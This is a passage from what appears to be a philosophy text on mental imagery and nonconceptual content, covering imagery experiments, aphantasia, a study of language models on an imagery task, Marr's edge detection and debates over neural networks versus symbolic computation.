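Finke and colleagues read out instructions instead of showing people a figure. For example, they asked people to imagine a capital D, turn it ninety degrees to the left, and put a capital J underneath. Eleven people pictured this correctly, judging by their later drawings, and ten of them recognised an umbrella before drawing it.

To rule out guessing, the researchers asked people to name the object after every step. Nobody named the umbrella before the J was in place. Across all six patterns, nobody was right after the first step, and only three guesses out of seventy-two were right after the second. In an earlier experiment, people who had put the pieces together wrongly never found the intended object or any other that fitted, so people weren't working out the answer from the words. In the umbrella experiment as a whole, people who had pictured a pattern correctly recognised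 it about 48% of the time.

Chambers and Reisberg had already explained results of this kind by saying that the first image reminds people of something with the same shape, and that people then replace it with a new image. Finke and colleagues reply that this still requires the first image to preserve its shape. After all, the idea of a J under a tilted D includes nothing about umbrellas. And anyone who insists that an image with a new interpretation must be a new image is only deciding how to use the word "image".

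They illustrate the point with two machines with video cameras aimed at a checkerboard. Each stores the pattern of light as a grid of digits and checks it for the letter X. When someone takes the board away, one machine keeps only the result, while the other keeps both the result and the grid. Only the machine with the grid can answer a new question about the board, such as whether it showed a tilted plus sign. The umbrella example suggests that people keep something like the grid.

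### Experiments that reconcile them

Finke and colleagues suggest that people couldn't find the rabbit because it requires a different kind of change, in which the duck's bill becomes the rabbit's ears and the back of the duck's head becomes the front of the rabbit's. With the umbrella, the instructions had already fixed which way up everything was, so people only had to recognise the result. In *Mental images can be ambiguous*, Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992) found the same pattern. People often gave new meanings to the parts of an image, but switched its top and bottom or its front and back mainly when the researchers gave them a hint.

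The hints can be quite explicit. In 1991 Ira Hyman and Ulric Neisser told people that the figure could also be seen as another animal, and that the back of the head they had seen was the front of the other animal's head. Eleven out of twenty people then found the second animal.

What people do while they look at the figure also matters. Brandimonte and Gerbino (1993), in *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding*, showed adults the duck/rabbit for two seconds and asked half of them to repeat "la-la" as they looked, which makes it hard to name things silently. With hints like Hyman and Neisser's, thirteen of the twenty who said "la-la" later found the second animal in their mental image, compared with five of the twenty who stayed silent. Without hints, eight of twenty and one of twenty found it. Saying "la-la" only later, while examining the image, made no difference. Six-year-olds, who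 tend to remember pictures as pictures rather than as words, did about as well whether they said "la-la" while looking (eight of twenty) or stayed silent (seven of twenty).

This suggests that the people who named the figure "duck" hindered their own later search. The name seems to have made the shape harder to use, but it can't have erased the shape, because Chambers and Reisberg's participants drew it well enough to find the rabbit on paper.

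Some of these successes may not have come from the image, because people who had practised with ambiguous figures might have noticed the second animal while still looking at the drawing. Kamermans, Pouw and colleagues (2017), in *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues*, report that Peter Slezak found that people did better after seeing one ambiguous figure. To avoid this problem, Fred Mast and Stephen Kosslyn (2002) did not mention ambiguity until people had memorised a face that becomes a different face upside down. Sixteen out of thirty-six then found the other face in their image, but they had fragments of the drawing in front of them to help.

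Kamermans and colleagues also removed the fragments. People studied cut-out animals for thirty seconds, including a swan that becomes an elephant when turned over, and learned about ambiguous figures only afterwards. Then they closed their eyes and turned the image upside down in their minds. Eleven out of thirty-six found a second animal. The rate depended a good deal on the figure, since six of the nine people given the swan and elephant succeeded, compared with five of the other twenty-seven. Still, these successes seem enough to refute the claim that nobody can reinterpret a mental image.

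### What comes with an image

But Reisberg and Chambers were right about something else. In another experiment, they showed fifteen people abstract shapes and asked them to picture each one turned by a certain amount, then draw it. The tenth was an outline of Texas lying on its side. Nobody recognised it after mentally turning it upright, even when told that it resembled a familiar geographical form. The researchers then showed the same shape to a new group and asked them to think of its left side as the top instead of turning it. Seven out of fifteen recognised Texas.

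When we turn a shape in imagination, we still take the same side to be its top, just as Mach's square becomes a tilted square rather than a diamond. So a mental image has a top and a bottom, and probably also a front, a back and a division into figure and background. This is a kind of interpretation, but it needn't involve concepts. On Peacocke's account of Mach's figure, seeing a symmetry needn't involve them either.

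Reisberg and Chambers stress that perceptions are no more ambiguous than images. Someone who sees the drawing as a duck has a definite experience, and only the drawing is ambiguous. Perception's only advantage is that the drawing is still there when she looks again. If images were conceptual because they come with an interpretation, perceptions would be conceptual too, and Tye's account of the duck/rabbit denies that they are.

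The umbrella result doesn't settle the debate in favor of nonconceptualists. Finke and colleagues conclude that images contain "nonconceptual geometric information", meaning information about shape that doesn't depend on how a person has categorized the object. Their participants had concepts for everything they were asked to picture, including the letters and the rotations. Conceptualists can accept that an image contains more than the concept a person started with.

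The abstract shapes make a better test. The people in the Texas experiments pictured and drew shapes they had no names for, so if their images were conceptual, the concepts were probably demonstrative ones, like "shaped thus". Here conceptualists have an advantage they lacked with the paint chips. McDowell required a demonstrative concept to outlast the experience, and Kelly's viewer did not meet that requirement. A person who can picture a shape after it has gone has remembered it, at least roughly. But Heck's question about priority also arises here, since it is natural to say that she can think "that shape" about an absent shape because she is picturing it.

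## Whether mental imagery can be carried by sentences

People who pictured a J under a D lying on its side sometimes noticed that the result looked like an umbrella, so their images must have preserved the letters' shapes well enough for them to notice something new. A sentence doesn't seem able to do this. The words "a J under a D lying on its side" aren't shaped like an umbrella, and the "J" isn't under the "D". Many psychologists and philosophers conclude that images represent things as pictures do, through spatial relations of their own. This suggests another argument against computational models of the mind. If picturing something requires a picture-like representation, and computers have only language-like symbols, then no computer can picture things as we do.

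The part about computers is easy to doubt, since computers store photographs. The claim about picturing is harder to judge, and psychologists have argued about it since the 1970s. Block calls Stephen Kosslyn perhaps the most notable recent defender of the view that mental images are like pictures, and Zenon Pylyshyn a notable opponent. Pylyshyn, who also proposed that early vision tracks objects without concepts, thinks that mental images consist of something like sentences in a language of thought.

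### Turning objects and crossing maps

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler reported an experiment with pairs of drawings of objects built from cubes. In each pair, the second object was either the first one turned to a new position or a turned mirror image of it, and people pressed a button to say which. When the objects were the same, the time people took to say so rose in direct proportion to the angle between them. According to Emory University's *Mental Rotation*, a laboratory exercise for students, the rate was 60 degrees per second, and each person did 800 trials. So

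$$t = t_0 + \frac{\theta}{60}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle in degrees and $t_0$ is the time in seconds that people need when there is no difference in angle. An object turned through 120° takes them a second longer than one turned through 60°. Most of the participants said afterwards that they had imagined turning one object until it matched the other. It made no difference whether the objects differed by a turn in the plane of the page or by a turn in depth, although a turn in depth changes the drawing much more.

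The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, by Nigel Thomas, describes other explanations. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's eyes and suggested that people took longer at larger angles because they looked back and forth more often. But Lynn Cooper and Shepard had already found a similar effect when people judged whether a single tilted letter was normal or backward, with no second drawing to look at. Given a second's notice of the letter and its tilt, people answered in about 400 milliseconds whatever the tilt, as if they had done the turning in advance. People blind from birth show the rotation effect too, presumably with shapes they know by touch, so the effect doesn't depend on specifically visual images.

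In a 1978 experiment on how people move their attention across a mental image, Kosslyn and his colleagues had participants memorise a map with places such as a church, a beach and a tree. Participants then pictured the map, concentrated on the church, and pressed a button when they could "see" another place the experimenter named. They took longer when the place was further from the church on the map. People also take longer to report that a mouse has whiskers when they imagine the mouse as tiny.

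We would expect these results if an image has distances and sizes of its own. A description can state distances and sizes without having corresponding ones itself. For example, "The beach is nine miles from the church" has the same number of words as "The beach is two miles from the church".

### What people know about seeing

Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, replies that the results may come from what people know rather than from how their minds store images. He describes a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a pair of long-short pulses. The pulses are Morse code for English words, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c", so someone could study the box's wiring for years without finding the reason for it.

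Pylyshyn thinks that the results of image-scanning experiments reflect what he calls tacit knowledge. When asked to picture a map and look across it, people take this as a request to act out looking across a real map. They know that looking across a greater distance takes longer, though they may never have put this into words, so they take longer. Similarly, someone who pictures a yellow filter over a blue one may "see" green, but only if she knows how filters mix colours. She could picture the overlap as any colour she liked, so nothing in the image determines the answer.

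To test the idea, Pylyshyn asks whether changing people's beliefs about the task changes their times in a way that makes sense given the new belief. He and Liam Bannon showed people a map on which each light went off as the next came on. People then pictured the map and pressed a button each time they could "see" the next light. Their times had no relation to the distances between the lights. In another experiment, people concentrated on one place on an imagined map and then gave its compass direction from a second place. They had to concentrate on the second place to answer, but again the distance made no difference. Other researchers found that people took longer to mentally cross a distance labelled 80 miles than one of the same length on the map labelled 20 miles.

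Together these experiments show that people don't have to cross the space between two places in an image. They leave open whether a picture is involved when people do cross it, because we can also jump from one place to another on a real map. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker found an effect of distance without asking anyone to scan. People saw some dots, then an arrow on a blank screen, and said whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been. They took longer when the dot had been further away. People asked to predict the results expected this, but didn't expect responses to be slow at the very shortest distance too. Finke and Pinker concluded that tacit knowledge couldn't explain the results. Pylyshyn attributes the slowness at the shortest distance to a separate cause, perhaps crowded attention. He may be right, but tacit knowledge would still have to explain the other results, in a task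 where people had no obvious reason to act anything out.

Pylyshyn proposes that picturing a thing uses the same kind of representation as thinking about it in other ways, and differs only in being about how the thing looks. He calls this a null hypothesis, to be kept until someone refutes it, and admits that he doesn't really believe it. He argues that nobody has said clearly what else is special about images.

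People often object to Pylyshyn's view that mental images are descriptions in a language of thought, because picturing a cat feels nothing like reciting a description of one. Thomas replies on Pylyshyn's behalf, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, that if there are sentences in a language of thought, we are never aware of them as sentences, only of what they represent. Pylyshyn presumably thinks that seeing a cat also ends in such a description, which would explain why picturing a cat is like seeing one. Picturing a cat isn't much like looking at a picture of a cat either, since we can't turn a mental image over and look at the back as we can with a photograph.

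### Pictures and descriptions in a computer

The rotation results may favour neither side. Suppose a computer describes a flat shape by listing the coordinates of its corners. To turn the shape through an angle $\theta$, it replaces each corner $(x, y)$ with

$$(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\ \ x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$$

A computer that stores a shape as a list of sentences can take as long to turn it 10° as 170°, so the list format doesn't predict that larger turns take longer. Neither does a grid of light and dark points, because the computer can calculate directly where each point should go. Either program would match Shepard and Metzler's participants if it turned the shape one degree at a time, sixty times a second. The results suggest that people go through the angles in between, but they don't show what kind of representation people use at each angle.

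In 1978 John Anderson offered a formal proof that a picture theory and a description theory can always make the same predictions, given suitable assumptions about how the mind uses the representations. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had already argued that picture theory has an advantage, because description theorists have to add their assumptions after the effects are found, whereas the idea of inner pictures led psychologists to look for those effects. This is a good reason to call picture theory fruitful. But picture theorists also need an added assumption to explain why larger mental rotations take longer, because a computer can turn a picture in one step.

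Kosslyn's own theory was also computational. In the late 1970s he and Steven Shwartz wrote a program that built a crude picture from a stored file, displayed it on a screen, and rotated or moved it. His "quasi-pictures" were digitised pictures in such a program. Pylyshyn objects that such a picture is only an array of data, which looks like a picture when we print it in rows and columns. He thinks it is a description under another name. Both sides were proposing things that a computer could do, so proving that images are pictures in Kosslyn's sense would not show that computation cannot capture them.

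### Pictures in the visual cortex

The brain's earliest visual areas are laid out spatially, so neighbouring parts of what we see affect neighbouring parts of the cortex. Kosslyn, in *Mental Images and the Brain*, argues that these areas support picture-like representations when we see. If they also contribute when we imagine, imagery doesn't rely only on the kind of representation that underlies language. Pylyshyn's theory fits less easily with such a role, because it gives us no reason to expect that picturing a cat uses the machinery for seeing more than any other thought about cats does.

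There is good evidence that imagery involves these areas. *Topographical representations of mental images in primary visual cortex* reports that the place where activity is greatest shifts with the size of the imagined object, as it would in seeing. Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015), in *Mental Imagery*, review research in which seen and imagined things produced similar patterns of activity as early as the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They describe imagery as a weak form of perception. Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, declared the debate over and concluded that people can use picture-like representations as well as sentence-like ones.

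Pylyshyn had already argued that findings of this kind wouldn't settle the matter, since imagery and vision could share mechanisms without either of them using pictures. This seems too dismissive of the evidence about size, which concerns the layout of the activity as well as its location. But some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex can still form images, so imagery may not need a picture there. The argument against computers also requires more than the conclusion that people *can* use picture-like representations, because it has to show that no other kind would be enough.

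### Imagining as looking

Thomas thinks Kosslyn and Pylyshyn are both wrong, because both treat an image as something stored in the head. He argues against Kosslyn that a picture in the head would need something to look at it. In Kosslyn and Shwartz's program, the people watching the screen did this. The program drew and moved a shape, but nothing in the program interpreted the shape as a picture of anything.

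Thomas treats seeing as an activity. Someone looking for a cat under a hedge moves her eyes and attention to find out certain things, such as whether there are ears and whether the shape moves. On his account, she pictures a cat when she goes through some of these motions without expecting an answer. The image is an activity, in which she acts out looking for a cat and finding it, rather than a thing such as a picture or a description. Thomas calls this "seeing nothing-in-particular as a cat".

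Thomas's account explains several of the results quite well. It takes longer to act out looking across a wide gap than a narrow one, unless there is a reason to jump, as there was with Pylyshyn's lights. We would also expect the visual areas of the brain to be active. And an image would come with an interpretation, because looking for a duck is different from looking for a rabbit. It is harder to explain how people who acted out looking at a D and a J found an umbrella, which they hadn't been looking for. Thomas could say that they tried out looking for other things until one fitted, but then there must be something for it to fit.

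In *A non-symbolic theory of conscious content*, Thomas tries to develop such an account without inner symbols, an approach shared by researchers who think robots behave more intelligently without them. His theory seems to threaten symbolic computation, but not necessarily computation in general. In the 1970s, Arthur Farley wrote a computer simulation based on an earlier theory of this type, by Julian Hochberg.

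### People without images

Some people say they can't picture anything. Researchers call this aphantasia. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, estimate that three to five per cent of people have visual aphantasia, though most of them have very faint images and fewer than one in a hundred have none at all.

People with aphantasia, who report no mental images, seem to differ from other people in more than how they describe their experience. When each eye sees a different pattern, people are usually aware of only one at a time, and imagining one beforehand makes them more likely to see it. This effect is weaker in people with aphantasia. Frightening pictures make both groups sweat to the same degree, but frightening descriptions make those with aphantasia sweat less.

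People with aphantasia, who have little or no conscious mental imagery, do nearly as well as everyone else on many tasks that seem to need images. Kay, Keogh and Pearson found in 2024 that they were slower at mental rotation but more accurate, which suggests that rotating a shape in the mind doesn't require a conscious picture. People with aphantasia remember past events in less detail but no less accurately. Some studies have found that they have slightly poorer working memory, and others have found no difference. They have more trouble recognising faces, but mainly when the pictures are poor.

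How they manage this is disputed. Many say they use words. To remember a room, for example, a person might list what was in it and where. Monzel and colleagues suggest that such methods work until a task becomes too difficult, which would explain why the differences are small and inconsistent.

People with aphantasia may also lack only one kind of imagery. Psychologists distinguish *object* imagery, which represents how things look in detail, from *spatial* imagery, which represents where things are. When Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues asked people with aphantasia to draw rooms from memory, the participants left out objects but put the ones they remembered in the right places. Among people without aphantasia, results on image scanning correlate with how spatially they tend to think, not with how vivid their images are. If this explanation is right, rotation and scanning are not good tests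 of inner pictures. This would still leave open what format spatial imagery has, and a mental map may be neither a picture nor a list of sentences.

A third view is that people with aphantasia have images without being aware of them, much as patients with blindsight respond to things they say they can't see. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such images by scanning the primary visual cortex while people tried to imagine things. A computer could work out from the activity what each person was trying to imagine, equally well for people with and without aphantasia. *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), an announcement from UNSW, where some of the team work, describes the result as activity whose images remain unconscious.

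But in people with ordinary imagery, brain activity for an imagined thing resembled activity for the same thing seen, so a computer trained to recognise one could recognise the other. This did not work for people with aphantasia. Their activity was also on the same side of the brain as the imagined thing, whereas in ordinary seeing each half of the scene affects the opposite side of the brain.

In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) conclude that this activity in the visual cortex isn't unconscious imagery, because it lacks the likeness to perception that imagery usually has. They seem right, at least if "imagery" means something picture-like. A scanner can tell from a barcode that a tin contains tomato soup, but the barcode doesn't look like soup. Similarly, a computer can identify what someone is imagining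 from any pattern that varies reliably with it, whatever the pattern's format. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex are present in weak and strong imagers* supports the same caution. It reports that remembered patterns could be reconstructed from the early visual areas equally well whether or not people had vivid images.

Part of the disagreement is about what "mental imagery" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry on mental imagery defines it much as Nanay does, as a kind of perceptual representation, so an image needn't be conscious. It is still an open question whether the activity that Chang and colleagues found counts as *perceptual*.

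### The umbrella task for language models

All three explanations of aphantasia concern people, who have visual systems and may use them without knowing it. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave a version of the umbrella task to large language models, neural networks trained mostly on text to predict how a passage continues. If the task requires a picture, a system that takes in and produces words should do badly.

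McCarty and Morales used 60 sets of instructions. Twelve came from Finke and colleagues' original study, with clearer wording, and 48 were new, so that they couldn't have been in the models' training data. One new set puts two small o's side by side and touching, a third o on top in the middle, and a small v underneath. The result could be an ice cream, a bunch of flowers or some balloons. Some sets had as many as four steps, with turns and reflections.

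They compared the models with 100 people, each of whom heard 15 of the sets and had to answer without drawing anything. Because several answers could be reasonable, 376 other people looked at a drawing of each final shape and rated how well it represented each answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales also rated the answers themselves, because the outside raters gave high marks to literal answers such as "bd", and they averaged the two sets of ratings. These were the mean scores:

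| Who did the task | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro (OpenAI) | 3.31 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, when made to generate images | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (Alibaba), trained on text and images | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba), trained on text only | 1.58 |

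The best models, all from 2025, beat the average person. The result for o3 is less secure than the others because a gap that large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand, and McCarty and Morales had set a limit of about three in a thousand to account for their eighteen comparisons. Unlike the models, people sometimes said they didn't know the answer. Even if each of these 54 replies counted as a 1, they lowered the human average by only about 0.07.

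The models could have memorised some of the original twelve items, but none got all twelve right, and the new items make memory an unlikely explanation of the overall scores. The models had to put the pieces together in some way, and McCarty and Morales consider three explanations of how they did it.

One possibility is that the models reason purely in a language-like format, using what they have learned about shapes from text. The best evidence for this would be a good score from a model that had never learned from images, but no such model scored well. Qwen 3, which learned only from text, had the lowest score. Qwen 3 VL, which also learned from images, did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the four models with publicly available weights matched people, whether or not they had learned from images. These models were generally weaker than the best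 commercial ones, so their low scores don't show that images are necessary either. A fair test would compare two equally strong models that differed only in whether they had learned from images.

The most successful models had learned from images as well as text. The second explanation is that they learned facts from the images about how things look, but store them in something like a language. Of the three explanations, this one fits the results best, and McCarty and Morales cite evidence that models turn information from pictures into a more language-like form at an early stage. It also leaves the most unclear, because we don't know how much the images contributed.

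The third explanation is that the models make something like pictures internally. McCarty and Morales doubt this because models are bad at generating images that combine several parts correctly. When they told o3 to generate an image at each step and use it, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. But this shows only that a separate image generator didn't help. o3 could still make something like pictures internally and do worse when it had to rely on the generator's poor images.

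McCarty and Morales also varied how much reasoning GPT-5 wrote out before answering. Its score rose from 2.04 with the least reasoning to 2.53 with a little, 2.97 with a medium amount and 3.35 with the most. Because this reasoning is in words, sentences were probably part of how GPT-5 kept track of the shape from one step to the next. For example, a model can write that the curved side of the D now faces up, and use this when it adds the J.

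But the words might also be guiding a nonverbal representation, as the experimenters' spoken instructions guided the mental images of Finke and colleagues' participants. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers and works on these lists. McCarty and Morales mention research in which models trained only on text were given descriptions of moving through a space and developed an internal layout that matched it. So a system whose input and output are only words can still represent space internally in a map-like way. McCarty and Morales suggest that this might be the models' equivalent of spatial imagery. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that a system doesn't need to be shown a picture during the task, but weaker evidence that it does the task in sentences.

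### Getting the answer and picturing the shape

A person and a model who both answer "umbrella" may have represented different things on the way to the answer. One of McCarty and Morales's human participants had the lowest possible score on a standard questionnaire about the vividness of mental images, and so apparently had none, but came fifth out of a hundred on the task. Across all the participants, people with more vivid images did no better. So we can't conclude from a good score that a person pictured an umbrella, or that a model did.

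But to find a butterfly in two B's back to back with a v on top, the model must keep track of which way the curves face and where the v is. Its states therefore have some content about the figure, in the minimal sense that they could be right or wrong about it. It is harder to tell how much content they have. Someone who pictures the umbrella may picture the handle as a certain length compared with the top, and the whole figure as upright and in front of her. The instructions specify few of these details, and a model could answer "umbrella" without representing any of them. To find out whether it does represent them, researchers would have to ask it about details that the instructions leave open and check whether its answers are consistent. People's images may leave a good deal open too, as Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman have argued.

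Even if models leave out these details, sentences can express them. Someone could describe the umbrella's outline by listing the coordinates of a thousand points along it, including each point's distance and direction. The description would be very long, but it would specify a shape at a place as finely as any image we can form. It could even specify one of Peacocke's scenarios, which are sets of ways of filling space rather than pictures. A person whose brain used such a description wouldn't need the concept of a coordinate, just as Peacocke's viewer doesn't need the concept of saturation. So even if Pylyshyn is right that images are descriptions, they could have nonconceptual content.

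The description doesn't guarantee that anyone has a visual experience of the umbrella. Thomas complained that Kosslyn's program needed a person at the screen to see what the picture was of. The models avoid this problem because they use their own representations to reach an answer. But the participant who came fifth also used some representation to reach the answers, apparently without any visual experience of the shapes.

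## Symbolic programs, neural networks and subpersonal content

Ordinary seeing also depends on representations that nobody experiences. Before someone can recognise an umbrella, her visual system has to find its outline. David Marr proposed in *Vision* (1982) that it does this partly by calculation, and a computer can do the same calculation. If the result represents an edge, computation can capture some nonconceptual content.

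### Finding an edge

Suppose that a dark wall meets a pale door, and take eight neighbouring points across the join. The wall has a brightness of 20 and the door a brightness of 60. Marr's method first smooths the row, so that specks and flickers matter less. A simple way to do this is to replace each brightness $b$ with an average of itself and its two neighbours, in which it counts double:

$$s_i = \frac{b_{i-1} + 2b_i + b_{i+1}}{4}$$

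The method then works out how fast the change in brightness is itself changing, which mathematicians call the second derivative. For a row of separate points, we can use

$$d_i = s_{i-1} - 2s_i + s_{i+1}$$

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness $b$ | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Smoothed $s$ | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
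| Second derivative $d$ | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Between the fourth and fifth points, where the wall meets the door, $d$ changes from positive to negative. Marr called this change of sign a zero-crossing, and the last step is to mark it. A lamp on the right might make the brightness climb by an extra 2 at each point, but a steady climb has a second derivative of zero, so the zero-crossing stays where it is. For a whole image $I$, the calculation is

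$$\nabla^2 (G * I)$$

where $G * I$ is the image after blurring and $\nabla^2$ adds together the second derivatives across and down.

A state in a viewer's visual system that marks the zero-crossing seems to represent an edge. It can also misrepresent, for example when a shadow on a flat wall produces the same pattern. The viewer can be in this state without having the concept of a second derivative, so its content is nonconceptual by the state view's test.

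### Rules that speakers can't state

Similarly, English speakers can tell that "she" may refer to Anna in "Anna left when she was tired" but not in "She left when Anna was tired". Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition explain this by a rule about positions in sentence structure. They credit speakers with tacit knowledge of the rule, though most speakers lack the concepts needed to state it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that being unconscious is not the important feature of this knowledge. Most of us are rarely conscious of our belief that the earth goes round the sun, but we need the concepts of the earth and the sun to hold it. Stephen Stich pointed out in 1978 that tacit rules differ from beliefs because they are cut off from the rest of what a person thinks. Suppose a linguist tells a speaker that if English has a certain rule, then a famous theory is false. The speaker's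 language system may use that rule every day, but she can't conclude that the theory is false unless she also believes that English has the rule.

Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Representations of zero-crossings are also subdoxastic, as are representations of the speed of sound in Evans's account of hearing. A representation that can't combine with anything else the person thinks fails the Generality Constraint, which is good evidence that it isn't a concept. But being cut off from belief isn't what makes a content nonconceptual, for the reasons Toribio gave about early vision.

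### Whether the content is only "as if"

McDowell thinks that these states don't literally have content. In a 1994 paper, he held that we talk *as if* mechanisms inside a perceiver represented things because it helps us understand what they do, whereas only the perceiver herself really represents anything. John Searle had argued for much the same conclusion in 1990, on the grounds that a state with real content must be one its owner could at least become conscious of. This suggests a further argument against computational models:

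1. Computational theories of vision describe states of mechanisms inside the perceiver.
2. These states have only "as if" content.
3. The content of an experience is real content, and it belongs to the perceiver.
4. So computational theories don't describe the content of experience.

McDowell can accept that Marr's theory helps to explain how seeing is possible, just as a theory of the inner ear explains how people keep their balance even though the inner ear itself isn't trying to stay upright.

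Tyler Burge and Bermúdez both defend taking subpersonal content literally. A good reason to do so is that we need the idea of error. Someone may stumble because her visual system marked a shadow as the edge of a step. We explain the stumble by saying that a state inside her represented an edge where there wasn't one, and adding "as if" doesn't change this explanation. Vision scientists talk as if the content were literal, but this proves little by itself, since biologists also talk about what genes "want".

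Frances Egan has defended the use of representation in theories like Marr's, but her later view concedes part of McDowell's position. Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, distinguishes mathematical content from what she calls cognitive content. Mathematically, the filter's inputs represent numbers at points, and its outputs represent rates of change. This content is essential to the filter, because a device that calculated something else would be a different device, but the same filter could be used in an ear to smooth sounds. Cognitive content is about things in the world, such as edges. Egan thinks theorists assign it to explain how the calculation helps the creature to see, and she calls it an "intentional gloss" on the theory.

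Egan imagines a mechanism, Visua, whose states on Earth vary with edges. On another planet light behaves differently, and the states of an identical mechanism there vary with shadows, which are just as useful for getting about. A textbook for both planets might use the word "edgedow" for the content, to cover both edges and shadows. The mechanism performs the same calculation under all three descriptions, and Egan thinks the best description depends on what readers want explained.

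However, the choice of description isn't arbitrary. "Edge" would be a bad description on the second planet, and a defender of literal content can explain this by saying that the state really represents edges here and shadows there. The word "that" also picks out different things in different places, and nobody thinks its reference is a gloss. Egan replies that the natural facts leave too many candidates for what a state represents. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small pellets, so the state that triggers its tongue might represent flies, food or small dark moving things. This seems a good reason to think that subpersonal content is often indefinite, but a weaker reason to think it is only a way of talking.

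Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, goes further and argues that computation needs no content. His argument can be illustrated with a machine that reads two symbols and prints 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise. If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", the machine computes "or". If the meanings are swapped, the same machine computes "and". Nothing in its workings makes either interpretation the correct one, and it would work equally well if the symbols meant nothing. Schweizer concludes that people project content onto machines from outside, and he says the same about brains, if brains compute. On his view, the state that gets Jones to reach for a pint does so through its physical form. We can interpret that state as the belief that lager quenches thirst, but the interpretation plays no part in causing the action.

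Schweizer is right that a symbol's meaning has no causal effect inside the machine, but content could still be real in the way a coin's value is. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight and not to its value, but we have to mention the value to explain why people carry coins. If Schweizer's argument works, it also removes content from beliefs as thoroughly as from early vision, so it doesn't make nonconceptual content a special problem.

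The "as if" argument has the same limitation. A program that infers "at least two things are red" is also a mechanism, and if mechanisms have only "as if" content, computers can't have conceptual content either. McDowell is surely right that no single state of the visual system is the viewer's experience. But a theory can explain what a whole does by describing its parts. An engineer can explain how a car drives by describing its pistons, even though a piston can't drive. To show that no system of computing parts could be a perceiver, McDowell would have to say what a perceiver has that such a system must lack. His answer is the ability to respond to reasons, which he thinks requires concepts. So his argument is really that computers lack concepts, not that they can't have nonconceptual content.

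### Symbols that match words

Marr's program calculates with numbers. Philosophers who doubted in the 1980s that computers could capture experience were usually thinking instead of programs that store entries like RED(chip1), with symbols taken from the programmer's own vocabulary. It was natural to conclude that these programs could represent only what somebody already had a concept of.

In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Martin Davies argues that our ordinary conception of ourselves as thinkers, who have concepts and make inferences, supports a language of thought, and that this conflicts with modelling the mind as a neural network. Cussins was more hopeful, concluding that networks are a good way to model whatever is nonconceptual in experience.

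The restriction applies to one style of programming, however, and not to symbols in general, as the numerical codes for brightness have already shown.

### The dilemma about networks

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this feature of thought systematicity, and it is close to what the Generality Constraint requires. A language of thought explains it, because both thoughts use the same three symbols. Nothing guarantees that a network without such reusable parts can represent the second thought when it can represent the first, and a network that has them just implements a symbolic system.

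The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks, describes several replies. David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much, because the brain is a network and people think systematically. Kenneth Aizawa and others pointed out that a symbolic program can also handle "John loves Mary" and fail on "Mary loves John" if someone writes its rules that way. Explaining systematicity therefore takes more than the general design of either kind of system.

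Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 how a network could combine parts without keeping a separate symbol for each. Suppose that John is the pair of numbers $j = (3, 1)$ and Mary is $m = (1, 2)$. The role of loving is $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the role of being loved is $q = (0.8, -0.6)$. To represent "John loves Mary", multiply each person by his or her role and add the results:

$$M = j\,r^{T} + m\,q^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 1.8 \\ 2.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

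None of these four numbers stands for John, and neither does any pair of them. But multiplying $M$ by $r$ gives the one who loves, $(3, 1)$, or John. Multiplying by $q$ gives $(1, 2)$, or Mary. Swapping $j$ and $m$ gives a representation of "Mary loves John", so the method is systematic. Fodor thought that such schemes either fail to explain systematicity or implement symbols in disguise. Chalmers replied that a network can process such representations correctly without extracting the parts.

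Experiments with trained networks have produced mixed results. In 2018 João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained networks to follow commands built from words like "jump", "left" and "around". The networks correctly followed "jump around right", which was not in their training data, but did very badly on commands longer than any in that data.

More recent networks can develop something like symbols that nobody built in. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes a model that received a picture of six objects and a caption describing five of them, and had to describe the sixth. The model's states varied with the sixth object's position in the middle layers, and with its colour and shape only in later layers. The model seems to find the position first and then use it to look up the features, so the position works much like the pointer in an object file, which stands for an object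 whatever its features are.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were writing about thought, care a good deal whether a model is a network or a symbolic system, but the difference matters much less for nonconceptual content. If Beck is right that perceptual states don't recombine freely, a network that doesn't recombine its states freely may be a good model of perception. If another part of the network implements symbols, that part can model the judgments that follow from perception.

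### Two kinds of computation

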